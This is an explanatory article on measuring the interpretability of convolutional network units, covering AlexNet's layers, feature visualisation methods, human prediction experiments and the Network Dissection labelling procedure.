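# Interpretability of Convolutional Network Units as a Measure of Representation Quality

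## What is a unit in a convolutional network, and why might it stand for something?

A convolutional neural network is a computer model, used mostly on images, that makes a prediction by passing a picture through several layers of filters. Each filter responds to some visual pattern. The network learns these patterns by training on labelled examples, without a programmer choosing them. Since 2012, when a convolutional network won the leading image recognition contest by a wide margin, researchers have tried to work out what individual filters detect. Some filters respond to things that are easy to name, such as lamps or wheels, but others are harder to describe. This work raised the question of whether a network whose filters are easy to name has also learned a better way to represent images.

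The 2012 winner became known as AlexNet, after Alex Krizhevsky, who built it at the University of Toronto. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton trained it on 1.2 million photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of hand-labelled images (*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, 2012). For each image, the network gives a probability to each of 1,000 classes. The contest ranked entries by top-5 error, the share of test images whose correct label is not among the model's five most probable guesses. The winning entry, which averaged the predictions of seven networks, had an error of 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up. A single AlexNet had an error of 18.2%.

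A year later Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, complained that there was "no clear understanding of why" convolutional networks "perform so well". They also had a practical aim. They used pictures of what the inner layers respond to as a diagnostic tool, which helped them find designs that beat AlexNet. Researchers have hoped that intelligible units and high accuracy go together for about as long as they have studied these units.

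Accuracy has risen a lot since then. The usual measure is now top-1 accuracy, the share of images for which the model's most probable class matches the label. *MAPS* (2026), a study of twenty vision models, lists 56.5% for the standard version of AlexNet, 69.8% for GoogLeNet, from 2014, and 76.1% for ResNet-50, from 2015. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) tested ten recent models and measured 91.3% for the best of them, EVA-02, which is a transformer, a different design from AlexNet's. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) also call EVA-02 the best performer on this benchmark in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*. Volkov and colleagues relabelled the 50,000 test images and found about 12% of the original labels wrong, so there is little room left for measured accuracy to improve, and a one-point difference between two leading models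 may mean very little. The differences between AlexNet, GoogLeNet and ResNet-50 are too large for label errors to explain.

### From filter to activation map

A filter is a small block of numbers called weights. In AlexNet's first layer each filter covers a square of 11 by 11 pixels and has one weight for each pixel in each of the three colour channels, red, green and blue, which makes 363 weights. To apply it at one position, the network multiplies each weight by the pixel value beneath it, adds up the products, adds a constant, and replaces the total with zero if it is negative:

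a(p) = max(0, w · x(p) + b)

Here x(p) is the patch of image at position p, w is the list of weights, b is the constant, and a(p) is the resulting activation. The filter then moves four pixels along and the same computation repeats with the same weights, until it has covered the image. This sliding and repeating is the convolution that gives the network its name. It leaves a grid of 55 by 55 values, the filter's activation map, which is high wherever the image contains the filter's pattern. (The 2012 paper gives the input as 224 pixels wide, though a grid of exactly 55 positions needs 227.)

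A unit is one such filter, applied at every position, together with the map it produces. Feucht and Bau (2024) note in *Neuron Interpretation* that many researchers call the whole filter a "neuron", while others call it a "channel" and keep "neuron" for a single position in its map. AlexNet's often-quoted 650,000 neurons are mostly positions, with 290,400 in the first layer alone (55 × 55 × 96), but its five convolutional layers have only 1,376 filters in total. Counting by filter suits the question of meaning better, because a filter's weights are the same everywhere in the image, so the unit detects the same thing at every position.

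A layer is a set of units at the same stage of the computation. The first layer takes in pixels, and every later layer takes in the activation maps of the layer before it. After the first, second and fifth layers, AlexNet shrinks the maps by pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each 3 by 3 neighbourhood, with neighbourhoods spaced two positions apart.

| Layer | Units | Weights per filter | Activation map | Receptive field, in pixels |
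|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 96 | 11 × 11 × 3 | 55 × 55 | 11 × 11 |
| conv2 | 256 | 5 × 5 × 48 | 27 × 27 | 51 × 51 |
| conv3 | 384 | 3 × 3 × 256 | 13 × 13 | 99 × 99 |
| conv4 | 384 | 3 × 3 × 192 | 13 × 13 | 131 × 131 |
| conv5 | 256 | 3 × 3 × 192 | 13 × 13 | 163 × 163 |

The receptive field is the region of the original image that can affect one value in a unit's map. It grows with depth even though the filters get smaller. After the first pooling step, each value depends on a square 19 pixels wide, and neighbouring values lie 8 pixels apart. A conv2 filter spans five of these values in each direction, so it covers 19 + 4 × 8 = 51 pixels. By conv5 the receptive field is 163 pixels wide, nearly three quarters of the width of the image. That is big enough for a face or a whole dog, while the 11-pixel receptive field in conv1 has room for an edge or a patch of colour. If any convolutional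 units in AlexNet detect objects, they are therefore most likely to be in the last few convolutional layers.

Three fully connected layers follow conv5, with 4,096, 4,096 and 1,000 outputs. They have no grid of positions, and the last produces the class probabilities.

### Why only the first layer is easy to read

The weights of a first-layer filter correspond to coloured pixels, so anyone can print them as a small colour picture. Among image patches of the same overall strength, the product w · x is largest when the patch is proportional to the weights, so the picture shows the pattern that excites the unit most. When Krizhevsky and colleagues printed all 96 filters, they saw stripes and edges at various angles and spacings, along with blobs of colour. They had split the network between two graphics cards with limited connections between them. The filters on one card were largely insensitive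 to colour, while those on the other were mostly colour-specific. This division appeared in every training run, regardless of the random starting weights.

Conv5 filters cannot be interpreted this way. Each has 1,728 weights in 192 slices of 3 by 3, and each slice multiplies the activation map of a different conv4 unit instead of a colour channel. The same arithmetic still gives the input that excites the unit most, but only in terms of conv4 activations, such as "a lot of conv4 unit 17, none of unit 90". Understanding that input requires knowing what unit 17 detects, and unit 17's weights apply to conv3 units in the same way. The layers also can't be multiplied together into one big filter over pixels, because the network sets negative values to zero and pools at several points along the way, and which values survive depends on the image. Researchers therefore study deeper units by looking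 at the images that excite them or by matching their activity to named concepts.

### One unit or a pattern over many

All of that effort assumes that it makes sense to describe a single unit, an assumption with a long history in neuroscience. From the late 1950s, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded single cells in the visual cortex of cats, and later of monkeys, and found cells that fired for a bar or edge at one particular angle in one part of the visual field. AlexNet's first layer looks similar, with filters that contain oriented stripes. The similarity is partly built in, because Hubel and Wiesel's findings inspired the early designs of convolutional networks, with their small filters repeated across the image, but the stripes came from training.

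In 1972 the physiologist Horace Barlow generalized from findings like these to what he called a neuron doctrine for perception. He proposed that what a person perceives at any moment corresponds to activity in a small number of highly selective cells out of a very large population, and that each of the most selective cells stands for something about as complex as what a word names. If a convolutional network works the same way, labelling its units with words is the right way to describe it.

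The best-known evidence for such cells in people dates from 2005, when Quiroga and colleagues reported a cell in the hippocampus that fired for pictures of the actress Halle Berry, drawings of her and her written name, but not for other actors. Feucht and Bau recount the finding but say that such cells are contentious and that Gabriel Kreiman, one of the original researchers, has since come to doubt this line of work. Tests of both cells and artificial units are also limited by the number of pictures an experimenter can show. A cell that fires for one actress out of a hundred famous faces might fire just as strongly for something nobody thought to include.

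The network's structure gives another reason why a unit might stand for something. Each layer works only with the outputs of the layer before, so individual units might serve as meaningful input variables for later layers, as Feucht and Bau point out. For instance, a unit that reliably detects wheels would be useful for recognising cars, bicycles and prams.

The main reason to doubt that a unit stands for something is that a network can store information without any such unit. In a local code, each thing has its own unit. In a distributed code, each thing corresponds to a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit takes part in many patterns. Ten units that are either on or off can mark only ten things in a local code, but in a distributed code they have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 patterns, enough to give each of AlexNet's 1,000 classes its own. A single unit in the distributed code would be on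 for roughly half the classes. Someone who examined it alone would find that it responds to things with nothing in common, such as leopards, barbershops and piers, and could not name what it stands for, even though the ten units together identify the class.

Real networks may lie anywhere between these extremes. AlexNet has 256 units in conv5 and 1,000 classes to tell apart, so it cannot have one conv5 unit per class, although its units could still stand for parts or textures that several classes share. The training objective does not determine where a network falls, because it depends only on the probability that the network gives to the correct class. In the 2012 paper, Krizhevsky and colleagues compared images by the distance between their lists of 4,096 values in the last hidden layer. For a photograph of an elephant, the nearest training images were other elephants in a variety of poses,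 even though the pixels differed greatly. The list as a whole therefore separates elephants from other things, but the distances do not show whether any single value does.

### What makes a representation good

A layer's representation of an image is the full set of values its units produce for that image, which in conv5 is 43,264 numbers. Researchers usually judge a representation's quality by recognition performance, which they measure in two ways. The simpler is accuracy on the task the network was trained for, such as top-1 accuracy on ImageNet.

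The other is transfer. The researcher freezes the trained network, fixing its weights, and trains a new classifier on its representation, often for a different set of images and classes. The classifier is usually linear: it computes one weighted sum of the values for each class and picks the class with the highest sum. Such a simple classifier can do little to make up for a poor representation, so a good score suggests that the representation already separates the classes well. *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (2026) describes this test, commonly called linear probing, and cites 86.6% on ImageNet for DINO-v2, a network that learned its representation without labels. Researchers can also use the test to compare ways of training. In *Xray-Visual Models*, Mishra, Lin and colleagues (2026) rebalanced their training images so that rare concepts appeared more often,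 and linear-probe accuracy on ImageNet rose from 65.4% to 72.7%.

*A note on data-efficient finetuning of vision foundation models* (2026) reports tests of pretrained networks on eight tasks other than ImageNet, where each network was adapted by learning a change to the input image instead of a new classifier. Networks with higher ImageNet accuracy generally did better, but on some tasks the correlation was weak or even negative. A claim that one representation is better than another should therefore specify the task.

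Neither measure refers to single units. A linear classifier can combine the values in any proportions, so a distributed code can score as well as a local one that carries the same information. The definition of a good representation doesn't require nameable units, so only experiments can show whether the two are linked.

### Three claims to test

Unit interpretability is how well people can describe or predict what a unit responds to, and each study measures it differently. The idea that interpretability indicates a good representation combines three claims, each of which could be true even if the other two were false.

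One claim is that networks with more interpretable units recognise images better. Testing it means measuring interpretability and accuracy for each of several networks and checking whether the two rise together. This is difficult because networks differ in many respects at once. ResNet-50 is far deeper than AlexNet as well as more accurate, and depth might affect interpretability independently of accuracy.

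Another claim is that, within a single network, interpretable units contribute more to accuracy than the rest. The natural test is ablation, which means switching off a unit, usually by setting its output to zero, and measuring how much accuracy falls. In a cruder test, Krizhevsky and colleagues found that removing any one of AlexNet's middle layers lowered its top-1 accuracy by about two percentage points. That is evidence that depth helps, but removing a whole layer can't show whether its interpretable units matter more than the others. A highly accurate network might contain hundreds of interpretable units and depend on very few of them.

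The remaining claim is that making units more interpretable causes accuracy to change, for better or worse. To test this, a researcher must train the same design on the same images with and without added pressure towards interpretable units, then compare the results. A correlation across existing networks cannot replace this experiment. If larger training sets produced both interpretable units and high accuracy, the two would rise together across networks, but forcing a new network's units to be interpretable might not improve its accuracy, and could lower it.

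## How can you see what a unit responds to?

The simplest way to find out what a deep unit responds to is to run the network on many images and look at those that activate the unit most. Two other methods are meant to show more specifically what in those images matters. One traces an activation back to the pixels that produced it, and the other computes an artificial image from scratch. Each method produces a set of pictures, and a person still has to work out what they have in common.

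### Collecting the strongest patches

Girshick, Donahue and colleagues (2013), in *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation*, built an object detection system called R-CNN on AlexNet's design. To see what its units had learned, they resized about 10 million held-out image regions to fit the network's input and recorded one unit's activation for each. Then they sorted the regions from highest to lowest activation, dropped those that largely overlapped a higher-scoring one, and displayed the top 16. They didn't average the regions because they wanted to see the different kinds of things that activate the same unit.

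Girshick and colleagues looked at units after the pooling step that follows conv5, where the receptive field is 195 pixels wide, most of the image. Some units had an obvious theme, such as people, text or red blobs. The regions that activated another unit most strongly included both dog faces and arrays of dots. They concluded that the network seems to combine a few units tuned to particular classes with a distributed code for shape, texture, colour and material.

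This method uses real images and involves few design choices, but a patch contains many things besides the one the unit responds to. Zeiler and Fergus describe a conv5 unit whose nine most strongly activating patches seem to have little in common. It turned out to respond to the grass in the background.

The strongest patches also leave out whatever excites a unit less strongly. Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization*, wrote a program that displays a network's activations live while someone moves objects in front of a webcam. In a network nearly identical to AlexNet, they found a conv5 unit that responded to flowers on a blanket, even though its top nine images all showed dog faces.

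### Tracing an activation back to pixels

Zeiler and Fergus dealt with the problem of the cluttered patch by running the network's operations in reverse, using what they called a deconvolutional network, or deconvnet. For one image and one activation, it works as follows:

1. Run the image through the network, and record which position held the largest value in each pooling neighbourhood.
2. Keep the activation of interest and set all others in its layer to zero.
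3. Undo the pooling by putting each value back at its recorded position.
4. Set negative values to zero.
5. Apply the layer's own filters, flipped, which spreads each value over the positions that fed into it, in proportion to the weights.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 for each layer below until the result is a grid of pixels.

The result looks like a fragment of the original image, with the parts that contributed most standing out. For the grass unit, it shows the grass and leaves out the objects in front. Zeiler and Fergus did this for the nine strongest activations of each unit they examined. Layer 2 units responded to corners and combinations of edge and colour, and layer 3 units to textures such as mesh. Layer 4 units responded to dog faces and birds' legs, and layer 5 units to whole objects, such as keyboards or dogs in various poses. As a check, Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across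 some test images and recorded the activity of a layer 5 unit. The activity fell sharply when the square covered the region the deconvnet had highlighted.

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) showed in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* that using the deconvnet is almost the same as computing a gradient. The gradient measures how much the activation would change if each pixel changed slightly. The two methods differ only where the network sets negative values to zero. There, the gradient blocks the backward signal if the value was negative in the forward pass, while the deconvnet blocks it if the backward signal itself is negative.

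The deconvnet also depends on the pooling positions recorded in the first step. *Striving for Simplicity* (2014) reports that the method failed to produce sharp, recognisable structure for the higher layers of a network without max-pooling. This suggests that much of the detail in the pictures comes from the recorded positions, which are specific to each image, rather than from the unit's preferences.

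### How looking at filters led to a better AlexNet

When Zeiler and Fergus inspected AlexNet, they saw faults in its first two layers. The first-layer filters covered very fine and very coarse patterns, with little in between. The pictures for the second layer contained aliasing, false patterns caused by sampling an image too sparsely. They blamed the aliasing on the first layer's stride, the four-pixel step between filter positions. They reduced the filters to 7 by 7 pixels and the stride to 2. They also noticed a few first-layer filters dominating the others during training, so they capped the size of each filter's weights.

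The table gives error rates for single networks on ImageNet's validation images.

| Network | First-layer filters | First-layer stride | Top-1 error | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, as retrained by Zeiler and Fergus | 11 × 11 | 4 | 40.5% | 18.1% |
| Redesigned network | 7 × 7 | 2 | 38.4% | 16.5% |
| Redesigned network with more units in conv3 to conv5 | 7 × 7 | 2 | 37.5% | 16.0% |

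The redesign lowered top-5 error by 1.6 percentage points, so looking at filters can help a researcher spot a fault and guess at a repair. The result doesn't show that the new network did better because its units were easier to understand. With half the stride, the first layer applies each filter at about four times as many positions and passes on more information about the image, which could explain both the cleaner pictures and the lower error.

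The comparison also mixes several changes. Besides the filter size and first-layer stride, Zeiler and Fergus changed the second layer's stride and filled in connections in later layers that AlexNet lacked because it was split between two graphics cards. They report no network with only one of these changes, and they did not count how many units a person could name before and after. For comparison, the last row of the table shows that adding units to three layers, which was not a response to any fault in the pictures, reduced top-5 error by another half a point.

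### Computing an image from scratch

Both methods so far depend on which images a researcher has. *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (Erhan, Bengio and colleagues, 2009) had already proposed searching over all possible inputs for the one that excites a unit most, a method called activation maximisation. The search starts from random pixels, uses the gradient of the unit's activation to change every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the activation, and repeats until the activation stops rising. The network's weights stay fixed. Erhan and colleagues also rescaled the image to the same overall strength after each step, so that the search could not raise the activation just by scaling up the pixel values. For a first-layer unit, the result matches the picture of its filter, so the method extends such pictures to deeper layers.

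Erhan and colleagues tried this on non-convolutional networks, using handwritten digits 28 pixels wide and patches of natural images 12 pixels wide. Most of the nine random starting points led to roughly the same pattern. This surprised them, because a deep unit's activation could have many separate peaks.

Simonyan and colleagues were the first to apply the method to convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. They maximised the score of a class instead of the activation of a hidden unit, and subtracted a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared pixel values. Yosinski and colleagues give the general form for any unit:

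x* = arg max [ a(x) − R(x) ]

Here x is an image, a(x) is the unit's activation for it, R(x) is a penalty that is larger for less natural images, and x* is the image that maximises the difference. Researchers call this image a feature visualisation. The 2025 paper *Application of Sensitivity Analysis Methods for Studying Neural Network Models* still presents the method in this form.

Without the penalty, the search tends to produce an image full of extreme pixel values and fine, noisy patterns that strongly activate the unit but don't look like anything recognizable. This happens because almost every possible grid of pixel values is noise, and training on photographs does little to constrain how a unit responds to noise.

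There are two partial explanations for why fine patterns dominate. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) point to strides and pooling, which leave checkerboard patterns in the gradient. Yosinski and colleagues suggest that the network's weights also contribute. They found that the conv1 filters for the finest stripes had an average activation of 5.4, against 90 for the coarsest. Later layers may therefore need larger weights on the fine-stripe filters to use them, which would exaggerate fine stripes in the gradient.

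In practice, Yosinski and colleagues did not subtract a penalty. They alternated each step up the gradient with an operation r that makes the image slightly more natural:

x ← r( x + η ∂a/∂x )

The number η sets the step size, and r has four versions. One shrinks all the pixel values so that a few extreme ones don't dominate, and another blurs the image to remove fine noise. The other two clear the background by setting pixels to zero, one if they are faint and the other if they contribute little to the activation. The resulting images show recognisable wheels, eyes, faces and bottles. One conv5 unit responded to both human and animal faces, although ImageNet has no class for faces.

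However, Yosinski and colleagues chose their settings by trying 300 random combinations and keeping four that gave recognisable pictures, so a recognisable picture is weaker evidence about the unit than it seems.

Olah and colleagues produced clearer images for GoogLeNet, which many papers call InceptionV1. Part of their method was to shift, rotate and rescale the image slightly at random before each step, so that only patterns that survive small movements build up. They describe a trade-off in how strongly to favour natural images. In 2016, *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* used a second network, trained to generate realistic pictures, and obtained images that "look almost real". Olah and colleagues point out that with such a strong preference for realism, it may be unclear which parts of the picture come from the unit and which from the generator. Unrealistic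 images are still a problem too. In *VITAL*, Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) write that current methods often give unrecognisable images with repeated patterns and artefacts, and propose matching the statistics of natural images.

Olah and colleagues give the main argument for computing an image, even though photographs are much easier to collect: optimisation "separates the things causing behavior from things that merely correlate with the causes". Photographs of dogs nearly always contain both eyes and a face, so they cannot show which of the two excites a unit, but a computed image should contain only what excites it.

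A single image can still mislead. For one GoogLeNet unit, the image looked like the top of a dog's head. When Olah and colleagues computed several images at once, with a reward for differences between them, some had no eyes, which showed that the unit responded mostly to the texture of fur. It even responded to a photograph of a spoon with a similar texture and colour. For another unit, the varied images showed cats, foxes and cars.

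### Do the pictures help people predict a unit?

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested whether these pictures help people. In their forced-choice test, participants saw pictures that excite a GoogLeNet unit strongly and others that excite it very little, then picked which of two new photographs excites the unit more. Guessing would be correct 50% of the time. The example pictures were photographs in some trials and feature visualisations made with Olah and colleagues' method in others.

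Ten participants chose correctly 92% of the time with photographs and 82% with feature visualisations. With no examples, they were close to chance. They were more confident with photographs, and almost four seconds faster. In a second experiment, with 23 participants, the gap widened to 91% against 72%. When participants saw only one picture that strongly excited the unit, instead of nine of each kind, the scores fell to 73% and 64%.

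Experts did no better than lay people. Borowski and colleagues also found no significant difference between units that looked especially interpretable and units chosen at random. That eases the worry that published pictures come from a few unusually clear units, although a small experiment could miss a modest difference.

The scores are good evidence that people can recognise what strongly excites many of GoogLeNet's units. They don't show how fully people understand those units, because Borowski and colleagues deliberately made the task easy. The two new photographs came from opposite ends of the unit's range, so a participant could do well by recognising the strongest trigger without knowing anything about weaker ones. Photographs may also have had an advantage as examples because the test images were photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that the method is meant to explain how units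 behave on natural images. Researchers have since used the test to measure how interpretable units are and to compare whole networks.

A follow-up study, *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021), addressed the argument about causes. Its premise was that someone who knows what causes a unit's activation should be able to predict what happens when part of the image is covered. The researchers took photographs that strongly excite a GoogLeNet unit and made two copies of each. They covered part of each copy with a square of 90 by 90 pixels, placed where it lowered the activation most in one copy and least in the other. Participants had to pick the copy that still excited the unit more.

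The experiment involved 323 online participants. They were right 68% of the time when shown feature visualisations, and 66% to 67% of the time when shown photographs, a mixture of the two, or photographs blurred everywhere except at the most important patch. They were still right 60% of the time with no examples. Always choosing the copy in which the main object was less covered would have given 63%. The researchers also took the test and scored only one to six percentage points higher than the online participants.

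Feature visualisations helped a little, but no more than photographs did, even on the kind of question where they were supposed to have an advantage. The test is limited because a fixed square may cover only part of what matters, or several things at once. People also tended to do better when the two squares had very different effects, so some errors may come from pairs with nearly equal effects.

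### When a visualisation and a unit's behaviour come apart

In these tests, people struggled to get information out of feature visualisations. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, asked whether the information is there at all. They first built networks whose feature visualisations are misleading. Suppose one of GoogLeNet's output units responds to feathers and another to doughnuts. Geirhos and colleagues trained a small classifier to tell photographs from computed images, which it did with 99.49% accuracy. They then added a unit that copies the feather unit when the input is a photograph and the doughnut unit when it is not. The new unit responds to feathers in real images, but its feature visualisation shows a doughnut, because the search for a visualisation starts from noise and never passes through anything like a photograph. When they did this to the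 whole output layer, top-1 accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

Geirhos and colleagues also found a way to manipulate feature visualisations without a classifier. Computed images usually excite a unit far more than any photograph does, so they added filters to ResNet-50 that stay at zero until the activation exceeds the highest value they had seen for photographs. This made all 512 units of one layer give nearly the same feature visualisation, with no change in the network's accuracy.

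Few people have a reason to sabotage a network in this way, so Geirhos and colleagues also looked for a similar mismatch in an ordinary GoogLeNet. They computed images for its output units, fed them back in, and compared the activations in each layer with those for real photographs of the same class. They scaled the similarity so that two photographs of the same class would score 1 and two of different classes would score 0. The computed images scored close to 0 through the first two thirds of the layers, and their similarity to the photographs rose only in the last third.

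Some mismatch in the earliest layers may be harmless, because an image can have strange colours and textures and still show the right object. Geirhos and colleagues accept this, but the mismatch continued into layers that Olah and colleagues describe as responding to parts of objects. The check covered only output units, whose correct class is known, so it is less direct evidence about units in the middle of the network.

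Geirhos and colleagues also proved a limit on what any method of this kind can guarantee. Suppose someone knows which images excite a unit most and least, and the activations they produce, and uses a rule to predict the unit's response to other images. For any such rule and any unit, there is another possible unit with the same two extremes for which the rule does no better than always guessing the midpoint. The rule can't even reliably predict whether a new image's activation will be nearer the top or the bottom of the range. This is true even if the person knows that the unit belongs to a neural network.

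The proof concerns the worst case, so it rules out a guarantee, but feature visualisations may be much more reliable for real units. Borowski's participants could not have scored 82% if the visualisations carried no information about how units respond to photographs. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualisations to form ideas about a unit, and other methods, including photographs, to check them. The patches that activate a unit most strongly are also extremes, so they would make a poor check on their own. Photographs from the whole range of a unit's activation are more useful because they can reveal other responses, such as the response to flowers that Yosinski and colleagues found in their dog-face unit.

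## How is a unit matched to a named concept?

Comparing whole networks requires a label for each of hundreds or thousands of units. Researchers first paid people to look at the pictures that excite each unit and write a label. They later automated the work by comparing each unit's activation map with outlines that people had already drawn around lamps, wheels and many other things in photographs.

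### Asking people to name units

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, studied two networks with AlexNet's design. One had learned to recognise objects in ImageNet photographs, and the other to sort 2.4 million photographs from the Places collection into 205 kinds of scene, such as bedroom or art gallery. The scene-trained network had no object labels, so any of its units that detect beds or lamps do so only because this helped it recognise scenes.

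An experiment by Zhou and colleagues gave reason to expect such units. They took photographs with outlined objects and removed the objects one at a time, always choosing the one whose removal least lowered the network's score for the correct scene. They stopped when the network no longer recognised the scene. The bed remained in 87% of bedrooms, while a window remained in only 21%. In bookstores, a bookcase remained in 96%.

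Before naming a unit, Zhou and colleagues identified which part of an image it responded to. The receptive field sets the largest region that could matter, but a unit may depend on much less. They selected the images that activated the unit most from a pool of 200,000. They then made about 5,000 copies of each image and covered a different spot in each copy with an 11-by-11 patch of random pixels, moving the patch three pixels at a time. A large change in activation meant that the covered spot mattered. Finally, they aligned the maps of these changes on the position where the unit was most active and averaged them.

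| Layer | Largest region that could matter | Measured region, scene-trained | Measured region, object-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv1, after pooling | 19 pixels wide | 17.8 | 17.9 |
| conv2, after pooling | 67 | 37.4 | 36.7 |
| conv3 | 99 | 52.1 | 51.1 |
| conv4 | 131 | 60.0 | 60.4 |
| conv5, after pooling | 195 | 72.0 | 70.3 |

In the deepest layer, the measured region has about a seventh of the area of the theoretical one. The smaller region makes a unit easier to name, because a region 72 pixels wide may contain a lamp and little else, while one 195 pixels wide covers most of the room. The measurement may somewhat underestimate the region's size, since covering an 11-pixel patch might barely affect a unit that responds to something large.

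Zhou and colleagues hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. For each unit, a worker saw the 60 images that activated it most, cropped to the regions where it was active. The worker described a common theme in their own words, marked the images that didn't fit it, and assigned the theme to one of six groups, from simple elements and colours up to objects and whole scenes. To catch careless answers, Zhou and colleagues mixed in three images that the unit did not respond to, which workers had to reject before submitting.

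A unit's precision is the share of images that fitted the theme. Zhou and colleagues kept units with a precision above 75%, about 60% of the units in each layer. Zhou's slides from a later talk, *Understand and Leverage the Internal Representations of Convolutional Neural Networks*, show a lamp unit that passes with a precision of 84% and a pool table unit that fails with 70%.

In the scene-trained network, 141 of the 256 units in the last convolutional layer detected objects, based on the 2014 paper's count of 115 that did not. Zhou's slides list 151 object detectors for this network and 59 for the object-trained network. By either count, the scene-trained network had more than twice as many object detectors, even though it was trained without object labels. The object-trained network had 15 units that detected dogs, which makes sense because many ImageNet classes are dog breeds.

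Zhou and colleagues found that the number of units that detected an object correlated more strongly with the number of scene categories for which that object was the most informative clue (0.84) than with how often it appeared in scene photographs (0.54). This links nameable units to the task the network learned, though it doesn't show that the network would recognise scenes less well without them.

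In slides, Zhou calls labelling by hand "not scalable". Some versions of ResNet have more than a hundred layers, and a researcher who wants to compare twenty networks would have to repeat the labelling for each one. The 2014 study already contained part of a solution. Zhou and colleagues had tested some of the named units on photographs with outlined objects, measuring how well each unit's active area matched the outline. If a computer makes that comparison for every unit and every concept, it can also choose the label.

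### A dictionary of outlined concepts

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) turned this idea into a general method in *Network Dissection*. They needed photographs with labels for many kinds of things, including the colours and textures that early layers respond to, so they merged five existing datasets into one called Broden, for "broadly and densely labeled".

| Category | Number of concepts | Average number of images per concept | What a label covers |
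|---|---|---|---|
| Scene | 468 | 38 | whole image |
| Object | 584 | 491 | outlined region |
| Part | 234 | 854 | outlined region |
| Material | 32 | 1,703 | outlined region |
| Texture | 47 | 140 | whole image |
| Colour | 11 | 59,250 | individual pixels |

Bau and colleagues give the total as 1,197 concepts, but the rows add up to 1,376, perhaps because some words belong to more than one category. "Skyscraper", for example, can name an object or a scene.

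The datasets were made consistent by merging synonyms, dropping position words such as "left" and "top", and leaving out 29 words that were too general, such as "machine" for a car. Every remaining concept has at least ten images. One pixel can have several labels. For example, a pixel on the left front leg of a black cat is labeled "cat", "leg" and "black".

A unit can only receive a label that is in Broden. Bau and colleagues acknowledge that a unit might detect something people easily recognise and still score badly because the dataset has no label for it. Automation makes the labels consistent but limits them to a fixed vocabulary, whereas Mechanical Turk workers could write whatever they liked.

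### How Network Dissection labels a unit

The method treats every unit as if its job were to outline one concept, and measures how well it does. It needs no training, because the network only has to process each Broden image once. For a unit k, it works as follows:

1. Run every image x through the network and save the unit's activation map, A_k(x).
2. Pool the activations from all positions in all images, and find the cut-off T_k that only the top 0.5% exceed.
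3. Enlarge each map to the size of the image's label mask, filling in the values between grid points by interpolation.
4. Mark every pixel where the enlarged map reaches the cut-off. Call this set of pixels M_k(x).
5. For each concept c, compare the marked pixels with L_c(x), the pixels that people labelled as that concept, and compute the intersection over union, or IoU.
6. Give the unit the concept with the highest IoU, and count the unit as a detector if that IoU is above 0.04.

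The formula in step 5 adds up areas over many images before it divides:

IoU(k, c) = Σ |M_k(x) ∩ L_c(x)| / Σ |M_k(x) ∪ L_c(x)|

IoU is the number of pixels that are both marked by the unit and labelled with the concept, divided by the number that are marked, labelled or both. A unit therefore lowers its IoU by marking areas outside the concept or by missing parts of it. An IoU of 1 means the two sets of pixels are identical.

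Each unit has its own cut-off because units differ greatly in how strong their activations are. A single cut-off would mark half of every image for some units and nothing for others. Taking the top 0.5% of each unit's activations marks the same total area for every unit. In AlexNet's conv5, where each map has 169 positions, this comes to less than one position per image on average. For a good lamp detector, all the marked positions would be in images with lamps.

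Step 3 has to enlarge the map because the labels follow the outlines of objects to the pixel, while neighbouring values in a conv5 map are 16 pixels apart in the image. Interpolation turns a few high values into a smooth blob, which can't follow a thin lamp stand, so even a unit that responded to every lamp and nothing else would have an IoU well below 1. In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, a longer account of the method, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) single out bus and aeroplane detectors in two much deeper networks as especially good, with IoUs above 0.25.

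The group's laboratory, MIT CSAIL, has published the full output for several networks, including all 256 conv5 units of a scene-trained AlexNet. The best match is a car unit with an IoU of 0.19, and a wheel unit scores 0.12. Of the 256 units, 99 pass the threshold. One lamp unit falls just below it, with an IoU that rounds to 0.04.

Bau and colleagues score a whole layer by counting the different concepts that have at least one detector, which they call the number of unique detectors. The 99 units in the MIT list cover 61 concepts, because some concepts have several detectors, such as trees with six and grass with five. A hundred tree detectors would add no more to the score than one would, so a layer needs variety to score well. The score also depends on how specific Broden's labels are. If an object-trained network has 15 units for different kinds of dog, they can add only one to its score,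 because Broden's labels don't distinguish breeds.

Bau and colleagues could use a single number per layer to rank network designs by interpretability and to test whether random mixtures of units match concepts as well as individual units do.

### What does an IoU of 0.04 mean?

An example shows how low the threshold is. Suppose the images contain one million pixels in total. A unit marks 0.5% of them, or 5,000 pixels, and lamps cover 4,000. If 1,000 of the marked pixels fall on lamps, the union is 5,000 + 4,000 − 1,000 = 8,000 pixels, and the IoU is 1,000 / 8,000 = 0.125. The table compares this with a smaller overlap and with the overlap expected if the marked pixels were scattered at random.

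| Overlap, in pixels | Union, in pixels | IoU | Share of marked pixels that are lamp | Share of lamp pixels that are marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8,000 | 0.125 | 20% | 25% |
| 350 | 8,650 | 0.0405 | 7% | 8.75% |
| 20 (random) | 8,980 | 0.002 | 0.4% | 0.5% |

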